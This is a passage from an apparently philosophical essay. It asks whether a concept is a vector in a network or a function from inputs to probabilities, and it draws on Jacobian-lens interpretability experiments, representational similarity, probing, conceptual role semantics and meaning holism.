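Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept vector may register which relation the prompt is about, while the function vector carries it out. They also seriously consider that concept vectors may belong to a backup mechanism that normally has no effect. If the first suggestion is right, the defender could say that the concept is the pair of vectors. But the two vectors are at right angles even within one format, so they would be a pair only because of how they work together.

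### The Jacobian lens

Another way to choose among candidates is to look for the part of an activation that the model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives each token in the model's vocabulary one vector per layer. Moving an activation along the vector for "ramen" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "ramen" at that point or later.

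Every layer of a language model adds something to the vector at each token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix W, with one row per vocabulary token, to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, an older tool, applies W directly to the vectors of earlier layers. This often gives nonsense, because those layers may represent things in different coordinates.

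The J-lens first translates between the coordinates. Take the activation h at token t in layer ℓ. Change one of its entries very slightly and record how much each entry of the final vector changes, at the same token or at some later token t′. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such tables over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

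The scores are then W J_ℓ h, apart from a step that rescales the vector. The J-lens vector for a token is that token's row in the matrix W J_ℓ.

Averaging the Jacobian over contexts preserves the general tendency and weakens whatever was peculiar to one prompt. For example, suppose that activations have two entries, and that the Jacobian has the rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) in one context and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another. In the first context, the second entry of the activation strongly promotes whatever the first entry of the final vector stands for, but in the second context it doesn't. The average has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), which halves this effect and leaves the other entries unchanged.

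Now let the activation be (0, 1), and let W have the row (1, 0) for "ramen" and (0, 1) for "pizza". The average Jacobian turns the activation into (2, 1), so "ramen" scores 2 and "pizza" scores 1. The logit lens skips this step and gives "ramen" 0 and "pizza" 1. The J-lens vector for "ramen" is (1, 2), and its dot product with the original activation gives the score of 2 directly.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so freely adding J-lens vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the points one can reach by adding a small number of J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with positive weights. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

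### Splitting a concept in two

To test whether this small part matters, the researchers first made ordinary difference-of-means vectors. For "soccer", they asked the model to tell them about soccer, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

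Next, the researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it in one word. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for a sport that was not among its ten most likely answers. The new sport reached the top five answers on 88% of trials with pure J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-space parts of the difference-of-means vectors, and 5% with the remainders, even though the researchers scaled every change to the same size. The 5% fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space in a later layer.

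They got a similar result with concept injection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning in its answer but did not mention it earlier in the reply. Across many concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. Injecting only the J-space part of each vector worked almost as well, while injecting the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

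If the concept is a vector, then the J-space part looks like a strong candidate, at least for concepts that the model can report. But the J-lens selects vectors by their average effect on the model's words, so we should expect them to affect what the model reports. Their effects on other tasks are more informative. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a relevant experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". It also gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello" and the franc as the old currency. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

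So some state outside the J-space, or some part of the J-space that the swap missed, still kept the text in Spanish. A person who speaks Spanish without thinking about which language they are speaking may be in a similar position. We could reserve the word "concept" for what the model can report and reason with, which fits the usual idea that concepts are parts of thoughts. That is reasonable, but we would then be identifying the state by how the model uses it.

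### One vector per word

In one of the commentaries Anthropic invited from outside experts, Butlin and colleagues object more directly that the J-lens has one vector per token, and tokens are not concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may all be separate tokens with the same meaning. A punctuation mark may be a token with no meaning of this kind, while "sheepdog" may have no token of its own. The model might also distinguish a dog that acts from one that is acted on, and no token marks that difference.

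"The food Alice loves" has no token either. The lens might show "food", "Alice" and "ramen" as the model works out what to order, but we could not tell from that whether the model had combined them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and have tried extensions to longer words and phrases. Dehaene and Naccache note the opposite complication, that several tokens can describe the same idea. About 25 tokens can be active in the J-space at once, but these often amount to around six ideas.

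Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with two junior researchers on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean", and they found that the lens showed these tokens after puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to notice a pun. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent something similar, which the lens cannot show because they have no single token for it.

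Nanda's replication was otherwise mixed, though he considers the core claims confirmed. Swapping vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and tests with several languages and with misspelled words came out as expected. On questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the intermediate "France" worked, but swapping the answer "Paris" always worked better. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model may explain this. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an informal test on a much smaller and older model, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers examined.

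None of this refutes the claim that a concept is a vector. A defender can say that the J-lens is a rough instrument and that the true concept vectors lie near the ones it finds. She can also say that one concept has several vehicles, as a map may represent a river by both a blue line and a printed name. The line and the name belong together because both are about the same river, or because readers use them together, not because they look alike. A vector in the J-space and a vector outside it would need a similar connection, such as a shared subject or use, to be vehicles of one concept.

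### Different vectors, same behaviour

Suppose one network represents ramen with the activation (1, 0), and a later unit reads this activation with the weights (3, 1). The unit's value is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. In another network, the activation for ramen is (0, 1) and the later unit's weights are (1, 3), so its value is also 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. If the unit's value decides whether the network answers "ramen", the two networks give the same answer. But if we copy the first network's activation into the second, the second network's unit has a value of only 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.

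There is nothing special about these numbers. We can transform all of a network's activations h by any invertible matrix R and undo the change in the weights w that read them:

(w R⁻¹)(R h) = w h

Every choice of R gives a network with different vectors but the same result at this step. In a real network, R must also be compatible with whatever else acts on the activations, such as functions that apply to each unit separately. If the concept of ramen is identical to the vector (1, 0), the second network lacks the concept, however well it answers questions about ramen.

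Philosophers call this multiple realisation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus could presumably be in pain although its nervous system is very different from ours. Cara and Dev are more alike than a person and an octopus, but no neuron in Cara's head has an exact counterpart in Dev's. On a strict state account they could not share any concept, so the account would fail the test of sharing. The same problem arises within a single network, because the vector for "ramen" may change from one layer to the next. This is why the J-lens needs a separate Jacobian for each layer.

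### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing concepts by their positions in a space of possible activations, an approach often called state-space semantics. Stein (2014), in *The View from Vector Space*, attributes to him the controversial claim that mental states simply are patterns of neural activation. One of Churchland's favourite examples was a network that learned to tell faces from other things and to recognise particular people in new photographs. Each face has a position in the network's activation space, and similar faces lie near each other. On this view, two people could have similar concepts if those concepts had similar positions in each person's space.

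In an exchange that began in 1992, Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in different people's spaces. The axes of Cara's space are her neurons and the axes of Dev's are his, so saying that both have ramen at (0.2, 0.7) means nothing until we know which of his neurons correspond to which of hers.

In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell developed a measure that avoids this problem. They give both networks the same set of inputs and, within each network, calculate the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. They then measure how well the two lists of distances correlate.

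For example, one network might represent ramen as (0, 0), udon as (1, 0) and pizza as (0, 3). Another might have ramen at (5, 5), udon at (5, 6) and pizza at (2, 5). No activation occurs in both networks, but in each of them the distance is 1 from ramen to udon, 3 from ramen to pizza and about 3.16 from udon to pizza, so the correlation is perfect. The measure doesn't require us to match individual units, so it also works when one network has more units than the other. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed the same idea for neuroscience, where researchers want to compare the units of a model with recordings from a brain and don't know which correspond.

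Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours into categories. The networks received the colours in different codes and had different numbers of hidden units, but those that learned the task ended up with similar patterns of distances between activations. In a 1998 paper, Churchland presented this work as an answer to Fodor and Lepore. It answers the question about axes, but researchers can compare the distances only after matching each activation in one network with the activation that the same colour causes in the other.

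Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that Churchland had missed their point, and that even a good measure of similarity could not replace sameness of content. In one argument, about truth, they pointed out that lying in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" was not true while he lay in a coma. A theory on which "dead" means only something similar to being dead gets such cases wrong.

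Another argument concerns how thoughts combine. The word "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat", but similarity doesn't carry over from part to whole in this way. Cats are like leopards, since both are felines, and leopards are like explosions, since both are dangerous, but "cat" is not similar in meaning to any part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage". Fodor and Lepore think translation based on similarity fails for the same reason, because a finite set of rules for translating infinitely many sentences has to build the meaning of each sentence from its parts.

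They also argue that similarity cannot explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a good imitation. In our example, the thoughts "the food Alice loves" and "the food Ben loves" might have very similar vectors, but Dev will make a mistake if he orders for Alice based on his beliefs about the food Ben loves.

This last argument seems weaker than the others, because explaining Dev's behaviour requires sameness only within Dev. His desire to order the food Alice loves and his belief that it is ramen need to share a concept, as Sue's thoughts about wine did, but both are in his head and could contain the same vector. Neither what he orders nor how his concepts combine depends on whether that vector is identical to Cara's. A Churchlandian can therefore require identity within one thinker and only similarity between thinkers. The vectors for opposites would still be a problem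 for her, because they differ from one format to another within a single model.

The argument about truth is harder to answer. If Cara and Dev disagree about whether Alice's food contains pork, one of them is wrong only if they are thinking about the same food. A correlation of 0.9 between their patterns of distances does not guarantee that. Something other than similarity has to make both concepts about ramen. A concept's position in the space also depends on its distances to everything else there, so learning about udon could slightly alter the concept of ramen. This is a form of holism.

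### Do networks converge?

If all well-trained minds and models had nearly the same pattern of distances, the gap between similarity and sameness might seem small enough to ignore. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" predicts something like this, at least for neural networks that become good at modelling the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses the J-lens to compare language models with vision models and reports that they agree approximately up to a rotation. A supplement extends the result to video models.

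Rotation preserves all distances and angles, so agreement up to rotation is a strong form of agreement. Under it, (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in another would count as the same position if rotating the whole space by 90 degrees also aligned the other vectors. But the J-lens selects vectors by their effect on the output. The agreement is therefore between states that already have matching effects, and it may not extend to the much larger part of each activation outside the J-space.

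Comparisons with people give more mixed evidence. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning and brain recordings from speakers and listeners. The models converged with the human patterns only selectively, as the title indicates.

High similarity scores can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing distances can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism when the systems are complex and the inputs have many features. Suppose that every noodle dish in a test comes in a bowl and everything else comes on a plate. A network that responds to noodles and a network that responds to bowls could then have the same pattern of distances. We would discover the difference only by showing them noodles on a plate. Researchers also haven't agreed on a measure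 of similarity, and *Mind over metrics*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that the field has far too many competing ones.

Neural codes can even change within one animal, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In a study published in *Nature* in 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues recorded from the same neurons in the olfactory cortex of mice over several weeks. On any given day, the neurons' activity distinguished the smells the researchers presented. But when the researchers trained a linear classifier on the first day's recordings and tested it on later days, its accuracy declined to near chance over 32 days. Presenting a smell every day slowed the drift, and the drift sped up again when they stopped.

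If a mouse's concept of a smell were a particular firing pattern, the mouse would have replaced that concept within about a month. It seems more natural to say that the mouse recognises the same smell by a new pattern. Churchland could allow this if the distances between smells stayed the same while the individual neurons changed. The rest of the brain would also have to adjust, since a downstream area that kept reading the old pattern would do no better than the first day's classifier. A language model's vectors don't drift like this after training, because its weights stay fixed, but further training can change the vectors.

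### What a probe can add

So far we have assumed that a researcher can tell which vector is about ramen. She usually does this with a probe, and a probe can contain information that the network lacks. Suppose a network represents ramen as (1, 0, 0), pizza as (0, 1, 0) and salad as (0, 0, 1), and has never encountered Alice. A researcher who knows Alice trains a probe to answer "Is this the food Alice loves?" The probe learns the weights (1, −1, −1), which give ramen a positive score and the other two a negative one. It is right every time, even on new sentences about these foods. All the information about Alice came from the researcher's labels, and the network only distinguished the three foods.

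John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word a random label, so that every occurrence of "ramen" might get label 7. A network cannot have learned such labels from text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, which makes it much better evidence about the network, although it is slightly less accurate.

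Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Linear probes and small neural-network probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the neural networks were much better at learning the random labels, a difference that could not be seen from accuracy on the real task alone.

A control task shows how much a probe can memorise, but we need interventions like those in the previous section to find out whether the network uses the information. The J-lens avoids part of the difficulty because it needs no training on labelled examples. The researchers label the vector "ramen" because it makes the model more likely to produce that word. But this tells us what the vector means only if we already know what the word means. A vector that promoted the token "bank" could concern rivers or money, and we could not tell which from its average effect on that token.

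Another possibility is that a vector is about red because it occupies the same place among the other vectors as red does among the colours. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers this proposal. In some models, the vectors for "income", "payment" and "costs" lie close together, and researchers have compared the arrangement of vectors for colour words with a standard space of visible colours.

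A match of this kind is rarely unique. If the distances between a model's vectors for ramen, pizza and salad are 3, 4 and 5, they also match three towns that lie 3, 4 and 5 miles apart. More vectors and more kinds of relation would rule out most accidental matches. Even so, two structures can have the same shape without either representing the other, just as a crack in a wall might happen to follow the course of a river without being a map of it. Something must connect the vectors to colours or foods in particular, such as how the model uses the vectors or where they came from.

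### Is this still the state account?

A defender of the state account can accept much of this and say that the concept is whichever state plays the right role in a given network. "The food Alice loves" can refer to different foods at different times. In the same way, "the state that lets the model reason about ramen" may refer to (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in another, and a similar description may refer to one pattern in a mouse this month and a different pattern the next.

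This version is still a state account of what a concept is, and it keeps the main advantage of the original. A particular pattern in Dev's brain makes him order, and a researcher can change a particular vector in Claude to make it answer "rugby". But the version gives up the state account of when two concepts are the same. Cara and Dev don't have the same state, so if they share a concept, it is because their states play the same role or are both about ramen.

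Matching networks by geometry alone offers the best chance of avoiding this result. If the points in two activation spaces form patterns irregular enough to fit together in only one way, a researcher could match a state in one network to a state in the other without knowing what inputs caused them or what outputs they produced. But the states would correspond because of their relations to all the other states in their networks, and a position in a pattern does little to explain why someone orders ramen. To explain that, we need to know what puts a thinker in the state and what she does as a result.

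## Writing the concept as a function from inputs to probabilities

The role account identifies a concept with a pattern of causes and effects, not with the state that has them. Such a pattern is usually written as a function, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input.

### From truth values to probabilities

Frege already took concepts to be functions. In *Function and Concept*, a lecture he gave in Jena in 1891, he allowed functions to take any object as input, not only numbers. The function x² gives 9 for the input 3, and "x is a food Alice loves" gives True for ramen and False for pizza. For Frege, a concept is a function of one input whose output is always a truth value, and a relation is such a function with two inputs. For example, "x loves y" gives True for Alice and ramen. If we fix x as Alice, we get a function of y alone, which is a concept. Fixing x as Ben instead gives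 a different concept, whose output for pizza is True.

This function tells us what Alice loves, not what anyone thinks about it. It gives True for ramen whether Cara is sure of that or not. To describe Cara, we can replace the two truth values with the numbers between them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a concept this way:

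c: X → [0, 1]

Here X is the set of possible inputs, which are images in their work, and c(x) is the probability that the concept is present in image x. They offer this as a formal replacement for their field's usual practice of treating a concept as a short text such as "shiny blue feather".

A neuron is also a function of the image, since it has some activation for each one. A researcher can therefore find out what a neuron represents by going through a list of concepts and choosing the one whose function is most similar to the neuron's. The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Yan and colleagues simulate a case in which a concept occurs in 0.1% of images and a neuron is active on 5% of all images, including 90% of those with the concept. The two functions agree on 95% of images. But only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept, and a neuron that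 was never active would agree with the concept on 99.9% of images.

In this research, the values of c come from human annotators or from a second model that scores the images, not from the network under study. So c is the researchers' concept, which they use to describe a neuron. A role theorist who wants to say what *Cara's* concept is needs a function that describes Cara.

### Three different functions

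Theorists have had at least three functions in mind, and they are easy to confuse because all of them return probabilities.

The sorting function takes an item and returns the probability that it falls under the concept. For "the food Alice loves", Cara's function returns the probabilities we started with: 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. For "a food Alice loves", the values need not add up to 1, so she could give 0.9 to ramen and 0.7 to pizza.

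The inputs to this function have to be ways of presenting a dish to Dev, such as names, descriptions or pictures, rather than the dishes themselves. Dev gives ramen 0.98 when the menu calls it ramen. If ramen is also the cheapest dish, but he has no idea which dish is cheapest, he should say about one third when someone asks him whether Alice loves the cheapest dish. A function can't return both 0.98 and one third for the same input, so the input can't be the dish itself. Even with the right inputs, the sorting function leaves out what Dev infers or does once he has sorted the dish.

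The inference function takes two sentences, A and C, and returns P(A | C), the probability that the thinker gives A on the supposition that C. It comes from a 1977 paper by the philosopher Hartry Field. As Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, reports, Field gave two sentences A and B the same conceptual role if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

Let A be "Alice loves ramen" and B be "Alice loves the cheapest dish on the menu". Both are true. Let C be "Pizza is the cheapest dish on the menu". If Dev supposes C, he still gives A a probability of 0.98, because he has no reason to think the prices affect her tastes. But he gives B only 0.01, because B would then require her to love pizza. One such C is enough to show that A and B have different roles for Dev.

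Field's criterion applies to whole sentences, and the role of a phrase is whatever it contributes to the sentences that contain it. The criterion leaves out perception and action, because nothing in a table of conditional probabilities connects "That is ramen" with the smell of ramen. Block objects instead that the table cannot explain where new hypotheses come from. Cara divides all her probability among three foods, so no evidence about those foods could lead her to suspect that Alice really loves dumplings unless she first thinks of dumplings in some other way.

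It is also unclear whether the function should give the probabilities a reasonable person would assign or the ones real people do assign. Dietz, who takes Field's paper as a guide, describes conceptual roles as constraints on reasonable degrees of belief, so that logical truths, for example, must receive the highest value. Real people don't meet this standard. Block repeats Gilbert Harman's calculation that someone who updated on thirty pieces of evidence in the approved way would have to keep track of a billion conditional probabilities (thirty sentences, each true or false, allow 2³⁰ combinations). But if we describe people as they are, we may have to include the gambler's fallacy in their concept of chance. Block doesn't choose between the ideal and the actual probabilities.

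The response function takes everything a thinker has read, heard and seen and returns probabilities for what she says or does next. It is the easiest of the three to measure in a language model, because the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. After "Alice loves ramen. Ben loves pizza. Alice loves", a competent model gives a high probability to "ramen". But this function belongs to the model as a whole, and no part of it is marked as the concept of ramen. To find that part, a researcher has to look inside the model and see which changes affect which outputs. For example, the Jacobian lens defines a vector by its average effect on the model's words.

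### What happens when Cara learns something

Suppose Cara hears that Alice ordered ramen today. She thinks that Alice orders the food she loves with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, Cara should multiply her probability for each food by the probability of today's order if that is the food Alice loves:

- ramen: 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48
- pizza: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
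- salad: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

These add up to 0.52. Dividing each by 0.52 gives about 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, which are her new probabilities.

If Cara's concept is the sorting function from dishes to probabilities, then hearing about the lunch order replaced it with a different concept. Two functions are the same only if they agree on every input, and the old one gave 0.80 where the new one gives 0.92. This is a problem for the account, because Cara seems to have learned something about the food Alice loves, and to do that she must be able to think of the food Alice loves both before and after hearing about the order.

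We can avoid this by making the evidence an input as well. The function c(dish, evidence) then has a row for each thing that Cara might hear:

| Evidence | Ramen | Pizza | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Alice ordered ramen | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Alice ordered pizza | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) When Cara hears about the order, she moves from the first row to the second, but the table doesn't change, just as a tax table doesn't change when somebody's income does.

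Cara and Dev might even share the larger function. Suppose that both began by giving each food a probability of one third, and that the function takes the whole history of Alice's orders as its input. Someone who had seen her order ramen four times would now assign 0.976, 0.012 and 0.012, which is close to what Dev assigns. Someone who had seen two orders of ramen and one of pizza would assign 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, and a third order of ramen would change these to 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03. Cara's figures fall between these last two sets. She and Dev could therefore have the same function and differ only in what they have seen, if they started from the same probabilities and draw the same conclusions from an order.

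The new probabilities also help explain what Cara does. Suppose that getting Alice the right food is worth 1 to her and the wrong food is worth 0, while asking first guarantees the right food but loses her 0.1 in time and embarrassment. Asking is worth 0.9, so she should order without asking only if her probability for some food is above 0.9. When her highest probability is 0.80, she asks. After she hears about today's order, it is 0.92, and like Dev she can order without asking.

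### Conceptual role semantics

Conceptual role semantics, the general theory behind these functions, developed from Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version, which narrowed "use" to use in inference. On this view, someone has the concept "vixen" if she is prepared to infer "it is a vixen" from "it is a female fox", and "it is a mammal" from "it is a vixen". Harman and Field were mainly responsible for reviving the theory, and Block became one of its best-known defenders.

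Logical words are the theory's most convincing case. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND, which means conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q leads the thinker to accept P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads her to accept P and to accept Q. The symbol's appearance and material don't matter. We can start listing similar inferences for "the food Alice loves". If the food Alice loves is ramen, then Alice loves ramen. If she loves ramen and no other food, then the food Alice loves is ramen.

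A symbol in the head has many effects that have nothing to do with meaning. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains how to set these aside by comparing conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring eat things and flee from things, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that matter to human dining. Likewise, a conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and the like. In Block's example, even if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect is not part of what they mean.

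The 1998 article also says that a role covers what a thought *would* do if the stimuli or the thinker's other states were different. A function represents such a role well because it has an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Cara's table shows what she would think if Alice ordered pizza, even if Alice never does.

Role theorists disagree about where the inputs begin. They call a role "short-armed" if it stops at the thinker's skin, or includes only connections among her symbols, and "long-armed" if it extends into the world. Harman defended the long-armed version, in which ramen itself can be one of the causes that make up the role of Cara's concept. Others prefer a two-factor theory, which limits the role to what happens in the head and adds reference as a separate component of meaning.

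The theory also fits the way people learn technical terms. According to Block, students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by using them to solve problems, not from definitions that use only other words. But he called the question of when two conceptual roles are the same the crucial one for the theory, because a theory that defines concepts by their roles can't determine whether two concepts are the same without answering it. In 1986 he described the theory as so undeveloped that it was more of a framework.

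### Concepts as programs

Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg make a more definite proposal from cognitive science in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*. They write that "concepts are stochastic functions", meaning small programs that make random choices. They write these programs in Church, a language designed for this purpose.

A program for Cara needs two definitions. The first picks a person's favourite food, choosing ramen with probability 0.80, pizza with 0.15 and salad with 0.05. For simplicity, everyone gets the same starting probabilities. The program stores the result, so a person's favourite stays the same each time the program looks it up. The second definition picks what the person orders, which is the favourite with probability 0.6 and each of the other two foods with 0.2.

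To find out what Alice loves if she ordered ramen, we can run the program many times and discard every run in which she orders something else. Out of 10,000 runs, we expect her to love ramen in 8,000 and order it in 4,800 of them. She should love pizza in 1,500 runs and order ramen in 300 of them, and love salad in 500 runs and order ramen in 100 of them. That leaves 5,200 runs, and she loves ramen in 4,800 of them, or 92%. This agrees with Bayes' rule, even though the rule isn't written into the program.

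Church keeps the definitions, which are reusable knowledge, separate from the question and the evidence. So when Cara learns about an order, only the evidence changes. The same definitions apply to anyone, including a new friend, so replacing "Alice" with "Ben" in the question gives the food Ben loves.

Goodman and colleagues support their proposal with experiments on how people judge table tennis players. Their program gives each player a fixed strength, drawn from a bell curve, and a 10% chance of being lazy in any game. A lazy player plays at half strength. The stronger side wins. People saw the results of small tournaments and estimated one player's strength. For instance, if A beats B once and B then beats two others, A is probably strong, although she has played only one game. Across 20 patterns of results, people's average estimates correlated with the program's at 0.98.

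In another experiment, a commentator revealed after the tournament that a player had been lazy in one of the games. People revised their estimates, and the program's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the revised estimates. The researchers had added the commentator's remark as evidence without changing any definitions, as we would expect to work if people keep their concepts while their opinions change. However, the researchers had told people beforehand that strength was fixed and that players had a 10% chance of underperforming. The results therefore show that people reason well from these assumptions, but are weaker evidence that the concept of strength people already had took the same form.

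A program is more specific than the function it computes. One program might double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by 2, but both compute the same function. Goodman and colleagues place their proposal between a description of inputs and outputs and a description of psychological processes. This extra detail could help distinguish two concepts discussed earlier, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle". A program that compares a triangle's sides is different from one that compares its angles, so if concepts are programs, the two concepts can differ even though they apply to exactly the same triangles.

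### Meaning without reference

If roles are enough for concepts, a language model might have concepts of things it has never encountered, and Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that it probably does. They disagree with the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use English by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus has learned how "coconut" is used with other words, but it could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

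Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and can reason about the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist. They can also understand a word without having considered most of the things it applies to. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps from clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. This links "stamp" to other concepts, and when one of them changes, "stamp" changes too. For example, when people became able to pay by credit card, everyone knew immediately that they could buy stamps that way.

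The stamp example is less damaging to the opposing view than it looks. Someone who thinks that reference determines meaning can say that "postage stamp" has always referred to every possible stamp, including the glass ones, and that people can refer to things without listing them. The example does support a claim about how people decide whether something is a stamp, since they seem to rely on its connections to paying and delivering. "The king of San Francisco" is a better example against the view because it has no referent, just as "the food Alice loves" would have none if Alice loved no food.

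The next step is to show that language models have the right roles. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn about roles from text because people used concepts to produce it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite research in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colours, and models needed only a few examples to connect their words to real colours. Since 2022, the binding experiments described earlier have added more direct evidence that a model's internal states relate people to foods in roughly the right way.

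They hold that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, so one has to examine those states to settle the question. On this view, a model's good answers aren't enough, and neither are its architecture, training data and training objective. The response function is therefore evidence about the concept, but is not the concept itself.

Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who didn't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't identify it by its chemical composition. The word "water" still had meaning for those people, although they lacked part of its role. But they could find water, drink it and wash in it. The octopus has no such connection to coconuts, so it lacks much more than they did. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they treat it as one optional aspect of a role, alongside colour or emotional tone. They expect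 models with senses and the ability to act to have richer concepts.

### Different hardware and different descriptions

The role account does well on the cases that gave the state account the most trouble. The two networks that represent ramen with different vectors but give the same answers can share a concept, and so can Cara and Dev. A mouse whose neural code for a smell drifts can keep its concept, as long as the rest of its brain adjusts.

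Block describes a calculator that displays decimal digits but does its arithmetic in binary. When someone types 3 + 4, the machine converts the numbers to 11 and 100, adds them to get 111, and displays 7. The decimal "7" and the binary "111" look different, but they have the same computational role if we ignore the steps that convert one into the other. Block uses this to explain how an English word and a symbol in the brain can mean the same thing, and the same reasoning applies to symbols in two different brains.

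The account also distinguishes between ways of thinking about the same thing, since a thinker may draw different conclusions from each. As we saw, "Pizza is the cheapest dish on the menu" distinguishes Dev's two thoughts about Alice.

This gets harder once Dev finds out that ramen is the cheapest dish. If he becomes certain of it, he will give "Alice loves ramen" and "Alice loves the cheapest dish on the menu" the same probability whatever else he learns. The two sentences then seem to have the same role by the conditional-probability test. Yet he still thinks of the dish in two ways, and he knows that a new price list could make another dish the cheapest. A role theorist can say that Dev should always keep a little doubt, in which case the two sentences still differ in probability conditional on "Pizza is the cheapest dish on the menu". Or she can include in the role what Dev would think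 if he supposed something he is sure is false, which fits Block's point that a role includes what would happen as well as what does.

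## What it costs to identify the concept with a function

On the role account, Dev's two ways of thinking about one bowl of ramen involve different concepts. But Dev's concepts also differ from Cara's, which leads to the best-known objection to the account.

### Holism

We can measure how far apart the two friends are with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

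½ (|0.80 − 0.98| + |0.15 − 0.01| + |0.05 − 0.01|) = ½ (0.18 + 0.14 + 0.04) = 0.18

This is also the most by which they can differ about any group of foods (here, the group that contains only ramen). The distance is 0 only if two people agree about every food, so we can argue as follows:

1. If concepts are functions, two people share a concept only if their functions give the same output for every input.
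2. Cara's and Dev's functions for "the food Alice loves" give different outputs.
3. Therefore, Cara and Dev do not share the concept "the food Alice loves".

The problem spreads to other concepts, because roles consist of connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces a chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". If meanings are roles, a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the others. Someone who learns that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants would change what she means by "elephant". She could never strictly change her mind, because the sentence she now rejects would no longer mean what it meant when she accepted it.

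Cara's table included the evidence as an input, so she could learn about lunch without changing her concept. The table does less to explain how two people can share a concept. If Cara thinks Alice orders her favourite food six times in ten and Dev thinks seven, their tables will give different probabilities once Alice orders anything, even if Cara and Dev started with the same ones.

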